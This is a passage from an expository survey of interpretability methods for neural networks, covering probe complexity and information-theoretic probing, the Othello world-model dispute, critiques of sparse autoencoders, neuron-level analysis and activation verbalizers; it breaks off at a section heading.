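Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1. On one representation, the best probes reach 80% accuracy at complexity 0.2 and 90% at 0.6. On another, they reach 70% at 0.1 and 95% at 0.8. The areas are

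0.4 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.68

0.7 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.68

The hypervolumes are equal, but the first representation is better for a probe of medium complexity and the second for a very simple or very complex one. For this reason, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues recommend showing the curves as well as the hypervolumes.

They also found that simplicity is a poor goal by itself. If only the simplest probes count, the best representation for tagging parts of speech is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the word, because the probe then needs little more than a table of each word's tag. Choosing the most accurate probe regardless of complexity, on the other hand, amounts to building the best possible tagger. On full dependency parsing, where the probe must work out the grammatical structure of the whole sentence, they found a wide gap between representations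 that use context and those that don't. So the choice of task may matter as much as the choice of probe.

### Measuring effort in bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov combine accuracy and effort in one measure, the number of bits a sender, Alice, needs to send the labels to a receiver, Bob, who already has the representations. If both have a probe that assigns the correct label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so the message is short when the probe is confident and correct. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get one to him.

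The variational code includes this cost explicitly. Its length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E<sub>θ∼β</sub> [Σ log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)]

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is a representation, *y*<sub>i</sub> its label and θ the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on α, a prior over the weights, and training produces β, a distribution over weights that work. The first term is the cost of describing the weights. They are cheap if β stays close to α and expensive if the probe needs many precise values. The second term is the cost of the labels.

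With the online code, Alice doesn't send any weights. She sends the first *t*<sub>1</sub> labels without a probe, at log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With *S* blocks, the length is

L = t<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> K − Σ<sub>i=1…S−1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(block i + 1)

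where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one.

Suppose Alice has 1,600 labels, each "noun" or "verb", and is choosing between two representations, A and B. A probe trained on all 1,600 labels reaches 95% accuracy on either one, but the probe on B needs far more data to get there than the probe on A. To keep the calculation simple, assume that each probe gives its preferred answer a probability equal to its accuracy *a*. Encoding a label then takes an average of −*a* log<sub>2</sub> *a* − (1 − *a*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *a*) bits.

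| Labels sent | Training labels | Accuracy on A | Bits for A | Accuracy on B | Bits for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 90% | 47 | 60% | 97 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 95% | 57 | 70% | 176 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 95% | 115 | 80% | 289 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 95% | 229 | 90% | 375 |
| Total | | | 548 | | 1,037 |

The code for B is almost twice as long as the code for A, although the final accuracies are identical. If Bob had the finished probe from the start, the labels would take 458 bits with either representation. Voita and Titov interpret the bits beyond those 458 as the part of the code that describes the model, which is 90 bits for A and 579 for B.

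They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its random control, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers. The table gives online code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
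| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took many more bits to encode. The real tags had the shorter code in all ten probe settings, whereas accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight. Code length also separates the two contextual layers, which have nearly the same accuracy on the real task, and ranks the first layer higher. Selectivity with a linear probe had ranked the second layer higher because that layer had a lower control score, which code length on the real task doesn't use.

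Code length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger set of part-of-speech data, a probe scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when the contextual layers had random weights. The online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained network and 294,000 for the random one.

Code length still depends on choices made in advance. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object that a researcher can favour one probe over another by changing the prior over weights. The online code needs no such prior, but Alice and Bob must agree on an architecture and a training method. Code length also depends on the amount of data, so code lengths are comparable only when the dataset is the same. If the example continued to 160,000 labels with both probes at 95%, the two codes would differ by only about 1%, because the extra bits needed while a probe is learning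 are sent only once.

### What a limited decoder can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) change the definition of information itself in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Ordinary mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. They replace this reader with a family *V* of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about a label *Y* that remains after reading *X* is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can achieve:

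H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) = inf<sub>f∈V</sub> E[−log f[x](y)]

Here *f[x](y)* is the probability that predictor *f* gives to the correct label, and "inf" means the lowest value that members of the family can reach or approach. V-information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

*H*<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the lowest loss without access to *X*. If the family contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

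An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, because unlimited computation could break the code. But it has almost no V-information about its topic for a family of ordinary text classifiers, and decrypting it increases that V-information. V-information therefore doesn't obey the data-processing inequality and can rise from one layer to the next.

For a smaller example, suppose a representation contains two numbers, each randomly +1 or −1, and the label says whether they are equal. The two numbers determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But neither number alone helps predict the label, and the best linear probe gives both answers a probability of one half, so the linear V-information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the numbers and stores the product, a linear probe can read the label directly and the V-information rises to 1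 bit.

A probe's performance on new data gives an estimate of V-information. Xu and colleagues prove limits on the estimation error, which are tighter for simpler families of probes. Unlike code length, V-information doesn't depend on how many examples it takes to find the best probe. If the losses of the probes on A and B eventually levelled off at the same value, the two representations would have equal V-information.

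### What a representation adds to a baseline

A representation can be easy to decode and still add nothing to what the word itself reveals. The usual check is to subtract a baseline's score from the representation's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows why this check can fail.

Suppose 90% of the words in a text can have only one part of speech. A representation stores the correct tag for the other 10% and nothing for the rest. A baseline probe that reads only the word's identity gets all the unambiguous words right and half of the ambiguous ones, so its accuracy is 95%. A probe on the representation gets all the ambiguous words right and guesses 30% of the others correctly, so its accuracy is 37%. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the representation's gives −58 points, even though the representation stores the tags for the ambiguous words, half of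 which the baseline gets wrong.

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

gain = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

*B* is the baseline, *R* is the representation, and the square brackets mean that the probe receives both. The second probe receives a zero in place of the representation. In the example, a probe with both inputs scores 100%, so the gain is 5 points. When performance is measured by negative loss, the gain estimates conditional V-information, *H*<sub>V</sub>(Y | B) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(Y | B, R).

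Hewitt and colleagues used this method on the two contextual layers of ELMo, with ELMo's own word vectors as the baseline. With ordinary subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 bits of usable information about broad parts of speech and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap. Much of the second layer's apparent loss was information that the word vectors already supplied. In the language model RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that comes from context also lasted into much deeper layers than it appeared to with ordinary subtraction. For names and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend across layers.

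Garg (2026) adds an upper reference point in *How High Is 0.6?*. The floor is what a chosen set of simple inputs can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. The normalized score is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

When the data change, the conditional gain can fall because the distance between floor and ceiling has shrunk, even if the representation is no worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires estimating how much the true effects differ between studies. On a new kind of data, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the distance between floor and ceiling also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the representation still supplied about 95% of the available gain.

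Garg also calculated floors for well-known probing results on language models. One earlier study predicted the coordinates of places from a model's activations. For places around the world, short letter sequences in the name explained 61% of the variation, and the probes recovered 63% to 77% of the remainder. For places in New York City, the letter sequences explained 33%, while the probes on two models explained 22% and 36%. Borough names and street numbers could therefore account for the New York result, but spelling alone cannot account for the worldwide result.

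### The Othello dispute

All these measures require a researcher to choose a family of probes, and Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network stores information. A linear probe tests the hypothesis that the property corresponds to directions in activation space. This is a natural assumption for the final layer, which feeds a linear classifier, but training doesn't directly require earlier layers to satisfy it. A network trained on the board game Othello shows how the assumption can mislead.

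In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the sequence of squares played, not the board or the rules, and its top prediction for the next move was legal 99.99% of the time.

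Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes' error never fell below 20% on the trained network, and was at least 26.7% on a network with random weights. The MLP probes' error fell as low as 1.7% on the trained network, compared with at least 25.4% on the random one. They concluded that the trained network had a representation of the board, but not one with a simple linear form.

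Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. With the labels "black" and "white", a linear probe reached only 75.0% accuracy, while an MLP probe reached 98.7%. When they changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", according to whose turn it was, a linear probe reached 99.6%.

The reason is the same as in the example with two numbers. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let *s* be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is the product *m* × *s*, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can read *m* directly but can't multiply it by *s*, as an MLP can. Since the rules are the same for both players, "mine" is more useful than "black" for predicting legal moves.

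The MLP probe's success was still informative, because it had no comparable score on the random network. But it did not show how the network stored the board, because the MLP could do the multiplication itself. The linear probe's failure applied only to the labels it was trained on. Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predicted moves by adding the "mine" and "yours" directions to its activations, which is better evidence that they had found a form the network uses.

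Garg's floor for this task strengthens their case. A predictor that used who had placed each disc, but ignored all flips, reached 80% accuracy with the labels "black", "white" and "empty". The linear probe reached 74%, so its accuracy was no evidence that the network tracked flips. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe with these labels works even on an Othello network with a single layer.

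Relabelling made the structure linear in this case, but it may not always do so. Hewitt and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that the distance between two words in a sentence's grammatical tree matches the squared distance between their vectors after a linear transformation. A probe for this is not linear, because it squares numbers, but it tests a much more specific hypothesis about how the network stores grammar than an MLP does. Other researchers have since tested alternatives, such as distances in curved space.

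The right complexity for a probe therefore depends on the claim being tested. A researcher who claims that a representation has lost some information, for example that stored activations no longer reveal what a user typed, should use the strongest decoder available. SIPIT recovers the user's exact words from activations that might seem uninformative if tested only with a linear probe. A researcher who claims that the next layer could use the information needs probes that can compute roughly what that layer can, and causal tests that allow nonlinear maps raise the same issue. Reporting results from both kinds of probe is more useful than choosing one. In the Othello network, the gap between the linear probe's 20% error and the nonlinear probe's 2% was the sign that the linear probe had been trained to predict the wrong variable.

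## Do sparse autoencoders find a network's features or impose their own?

A probe can detect only properties that a researcher has thought to label, and in the Othello network researchers first chose the wrong labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features from activation vectors alone, without labels. It can therefore find features nobody expected, but there is no known set of correct features to check its dictionary against.

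### Sparsity as a prior

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons, the units of a network, often seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in activation space. An activation vector *x* with *n* numbers is then

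x = a<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>m</sub>f<sub>m</sub>

where the *f*s are feature directions, *m* is much larger than *n*, and nearly all the *a*s are zero for any one input. At most *n* directions can be perpendicular to one another, so the features must overlap. In a space with thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be small, and they do little harm if only a few features are active at a time.

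An SAE tries to recover these directions in two steps, an encoder and a decoder (in SAE terminology, only the second step is the decoder):

z = g(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

The list *z* has one number for each entry in the SAE's dictionary, and the function *g* sets most of these numbers to zero. Researchers call the entries latents, to distinguish them from the features the network itself may have. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one latent's direction, and *x̂* is the reconstructed activation vector. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 73,728 latents for vectors of 2,304 numbers.

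The standard training method minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by λ, which pushes most of them to zero. Some designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the *k* largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

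Up to a constant, this loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood times a prior, as in Bayes' theorem. The likelihood assumes normally distributed noise, and the prior makes larger latent values exponentially rarer. Unlike an image generator's prior, this one appears explicitly in the equation, but it can still change the result.

Suppose a network stores "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a red square produces (1, 1). Two latents with the true directions reconstruct this vector with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of about 1.41. If red squares are common and the SAE has a spare latent, using it for "red square" lowers the loss, although the network has no such feature.

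### What an encoder can detect

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of encoder brings further assumptions. With a standard ReLU encoder, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or with JumpReLU, a latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK latents compete with one another, which gives the regions where they are active more flexible shapes around a direction. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, as if all concepts had the same number of dimensions.

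Real concepts may not fit either description. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while truth may need only one.

They tested the assumptions on clusters of points that represented concepts. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters where no straight line could separate them from the rest. The best latents of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had a perfect F1 score of 1 on an outlying cluster, but at most about 0.5 on a cluster nearer the centre (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). In a second test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

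Their own design, SpaDE, activates latents according to the distance between the activation vector and a set of learned points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, and in a real vision model its best latents matched image categories better than those of the other designs. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and the artificial clusters fit that assumption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that an SAE based on directions can reconstruct any vector in the cone that its active directions span, whereas one based on points can only produce weighted averages of those points. Each design therefore limits in advance the shapes its reconstructions can take, much as the regressions in image decoding could output only weighted sums of their training features.

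### SAEs on untrained networks

A network with random weights was a useful baseline for probes, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized copies of each model. One copy had random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and randomized the rest. A third was the model before any training.

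In another test, the trained model received a null input of fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word entered the network as a different vector every time.

To score a latent's interpretability, a language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. It then sees passages with certain tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained and randomized versions often had similar reconstruction scores too. In the smallest models, the randomized versions did relatively worse.

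One explanation is that text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the words it could contain, and a random network preserves this structure. If an input vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *D* is a dictionary of directions and *z* is mostly zeros, multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse list *z* is the same, so an SAE could recover it from either vector. If one latent stands for the token "percent", the explanation "the word percent" will be accurate even if the network has learned nothing about percentages. The noise control fits this account, since it broke the link between a word and its vector, and the scores fell to about chance even though the network kept its trained weights.

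Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks create sparsity. A small random network made its outputs easier to reconstruct from a few latents, even when its inputs were Gaussian noise. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the trained and randomized models, in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract features. In the randomized models it stayed low, because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. So the SAEs captured something that came from training, but the interpretability score didn't reflect it, because a latent that detects a single word is at least as easy to describe as one that detects an abstract idea.

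The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess models, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, may not correspond to anything sparse in the list of moves.

### Data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they had chosen. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation vector was built from about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, so its size and sparsity matched the data. To measure recovery, they found the latent closest in direction to each true feature.

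In the easier setting, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) recovered almost none, although they explained roughly 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In the harder setting, some features were far more common than others, as they seem to be in real networks. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

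An SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct well partly because some features are active far more often than others. Their frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features supplied about 55% of all activations and the most common 43% supplied almost 99%. Explained variance gives little weight to rarely active features, however important they might be when active.

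This can't explain the easier setting, where every feature was equally common. The three designs must have found other directions there that reconstruct the data moderately well, which is stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't require the true features.

The artificial data may be unusually difficult because it has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on real activations typically used 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. But TopK scored nearly perfectly on the easier problem, so that problem was solvable. The researchers also tried a separate, more realistic benchmark with correlated features. There, with 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its best match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

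### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs trained on real activations with three versions whose training was restricted. A frozen decoder keeps its initial random directions, while the encoder learns when to use them. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

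They scored the SAEs on two tasks besides reconstruction and interpretability. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Causal editing tries to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The editing score averages success at making the intended change and success at avoiding unintended ones.

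The table shows results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the baselines' probing score comes from the frozen decoder and their editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline in the table matched the trained SAE on both tasks.

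#### What counts as a match

The size of a gap depends on the score a useless method would get. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. On editing, a method that changed nothing would score 0 for making the intended change and 1 for avoiding others, which also averages 0.5, so the frozen decoder kept only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage. Some of the other ties on editing are uninformative because even the trained SAEs barely beat 0.5, scoring 0.51 to 0.53 on a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama 3 8B.

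The paper's appendix gives significance tests for 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen version, across two designs and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three training runs per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two scores are equal.

The soft-frozen decoder accounts for six of the ten non-significant results on editing, and it isn't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

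d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where *r* is the random start and *u* is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose *u* freely. If it points *u* at a real feature, the latent's cosine similarity to that feature is about 0.6, compared with roughly 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is practically zero, but a latent can carry a good deal of information about a feature without pointing straight at it.

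Their own variations on the limit suggest that the learned part matters, because letting the decoder learn even a little recovered most of the performance lost by freezing it. The editing scores were 0.728, 0.712 and 0.681 with minimum similarities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, compared with 0.562 when the decoder was frozen at the same kind of starting directions.

Korznikov and colleagues reply, with good reason, that ordinary SAEs may not learn much more than this. In one training run, most decoder directions had barely moved after 5% of training, yet explained variance had reached 0.80, and its final value was 0.86.

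Korznikov and colleagues' case is strongest for interpretability and probing. A soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on interpretability, so a score of 0.90 is poor evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. On probing, even latents with random encoder weights scored 0.638, because the score comes from the best of 73,728 candidates and some will match a concept by luck. Keeping the best of five pictures inflated the scores of image decoders in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves, and recommend considering the gap on each metric separately.

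### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE discovers features already in the network, training it twice should give roughly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with a partner in the other and counted the latent as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

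SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents per SAE, the share was only 30%. Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

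The unshared latents could still be real features if each SAE learns a different sample from one very large set. In that case, training more SAEs should eventually produce a match for every latent. With nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one, and the trend in this share fitted a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls to zero. This is evidence against the sampling explanation, though nine SAEs are few for such an extrapolation.

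The overlap also depends on the SAE's design. It fell with larger SAEs and rose with longer training, and ReLU SAEs with the standard penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found more than 90% of latents shared. But different seeds can agree on a wrong result, because a strong enough prior will also produce the same answer every time. In the "red square" example, every seed could settle on the same merged latent.

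Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a network uses.

### SAEs against ordinary probes

A useful decomposition should help with some task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it helps with probing. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that reads a few well-chosen latents should need fewer examples than one that reads thousands of raw activations. Two of the paper's senior contributors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had helped build the SAEs it tested on Gemma 2 9B, so they were partly evaluating their own tools.

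"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" compares probes on SAE latents with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations, across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, the paper selects the method that does best on validation data, first from the standard methods alone and then with SAE probes added, and checks whether the addition improves results on the test data.

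With plenty of data, average performance fell slightly when the researcher could also choose SAE probes, which they did for 14 of the 113 tasks. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some training labels were wrong.

They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the latent responded mainly to the English phrase. A user could not have predicted this from the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms".

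An earlier report found a small advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain it. When their SAE probes could use each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text, they beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When the ordinary probes could learn which tokens to read, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

These results are evidence against using SAEs to build better classifiers, but they are weaker evidence about whether the latents are real features. An SAE's reconstruction loses some information, while an ordinary probe uses the original vector. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of a model's features might give a probe only a small advantage.

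### Neurons as a baseline

A network's neurons are already a set of units, and they need no second training run and have no reconstruction error. Anyone who claims that an SAE provides better units should therefore compare them with neurons. Researchers mostly skipped this comparison because they thought individual neurons mixed too many concepts to be interpretable. Two groups challenged that view in late 2026.

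*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) revisits the image network with the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in versions with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata attributes the original difficulty mostly to faults in the architecture and weak interpretability tools, not to superposition, and argues for studying networks directly instead of training a second model to untangle them. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

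In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B seems to have two unrelated triggers, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

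The test checks only whether a neuron contributes several concepts at once, so a neuron that contributes different concepts on different occasions could still pass. The result is therefore weaker than a claim that each neuron has a single meaning, but it does suggest that some neurons seemed to mix concepts because researchers described only their inputs.

Neurons also did reasonably well in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text and to steer models by adding a neuron's output to the activations. The neurons generally beat keyword search at detection but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

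It is less clear whether a network's behaviour depends on a manageable number of neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. In one model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts tested raised prediction loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 other models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number grew about twentyfold. A full account of one prediction would therefore involve far more neurons in a large model than in a small one, even if each neuron was easy to understand.

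Studying neurons doesn't completely avoid the problem of the prior, because researchers still rely on language models to describe what neurons do. Given Heap's results, a high score for these descriptions means little unless it is compared with the score for a random network. But no SAE has shaped the neurons themselves, and a researcher can switch off a neuron in the original network without first replacing the network's activations with an approximation.

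### Using SAEs to generate hypotheses

Some supporters of SAEs accept much of this evidence and defend a narrower use. Peng, Movva and colleagues state this position in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. An ordinary probe is usually better for a concept that a researcher can already name and label, but an SAE may be more useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for.

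Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that could distinguish human from AI-written texts in one dataset fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A classifier trained on it could therefore score well without learning anything about how AI writes.

The second dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The output of a latent that responded to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the sentences it flagged were in fact ungrammatical. A panel of three language models later judged a sample of 1,000 sentences, and its judgments differed from the labels on about a quarter of them. On those sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

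When the researchers went back and tried logistic regression, they found that it could have led them to both discoveries. The SAE still had practical advantages. Public libraries already describe many latents, and an SAE can suggest several separate reasons why two groups of texts differ, while a single probe combines them into one score.

The SAE's prior matters less in this kind of work, because it affects only which ideas a researcher tests. Counting full stops doesn't involve the SAE, and the result would be the same if a random direction had happened to suggest the idea. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite studies in which SAEs helped researchers remove a bias from a classifier and find unwanted features in a model trained to predict human preferences. Researchers can check those claims, too, against the original network's behaviour.

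Claims that something is absent have no such protection. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of a model's features could help show that the model will never lie. Failing to find a latent for deception would be weak evidence of this, because the feature might be too rare to affect the reconstruction loss, have a shape that the encoder can't detect, or appear only when the autoencoder is trained with a different random seed. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years pursuing a complete decomposition. Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words.

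## When one language model describes another's activations, whose knowledge does it report?

Unlike a linear probe, which contains no facts about the world, a verbalizer is a language model and contains many. It is often a copy of the model under study. When the verbalizer correctly answers a question about that model's activations, the fact it reports could have come from either model.

### Putting activations into a language model

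A language model splits its input into tokens, and each layer produces one activation vector per token. A researcher runs the target model on some text and saves the vectors from one layer. The verbalizer receives a separate prompt containing a question and one or more placeholder tokens. While the verbalizer processes this prompt, the researcher inserts the saved vectors at the placeholders. The verbalizer then writes its answer.

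Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses one language model to describe another's activations without any training. It usually takes one vector, from the last token of the target's input, and inserts it into a copy of the target. The copy can make some use of the vector because it has the same weights, but it has not been trained to describe one. Barez and colleagues explain that LatentQA addresses this problem by training on questions and answers. The training method, called Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), produces a verbalizer that reads the vectors from every token of the input.

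Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train on a broader mixture of about a million examples. Some 64,000 are LatentQA questions about a model's instructions, and 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. The other 600,000 ask for the words just before or after the saved activations. The oracle adds each saved vector to its own vector at the placeholder:

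h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here *h* is the oracle's vector and *v* is the saved one. The added vector always has the same length as *h*, so only the direction of *v* matters. Karvonen and colleagues chose to add to *h* because replacing it made the vectors at the placeholders grow up to 100,000-fold during training.

### Answering without the activations

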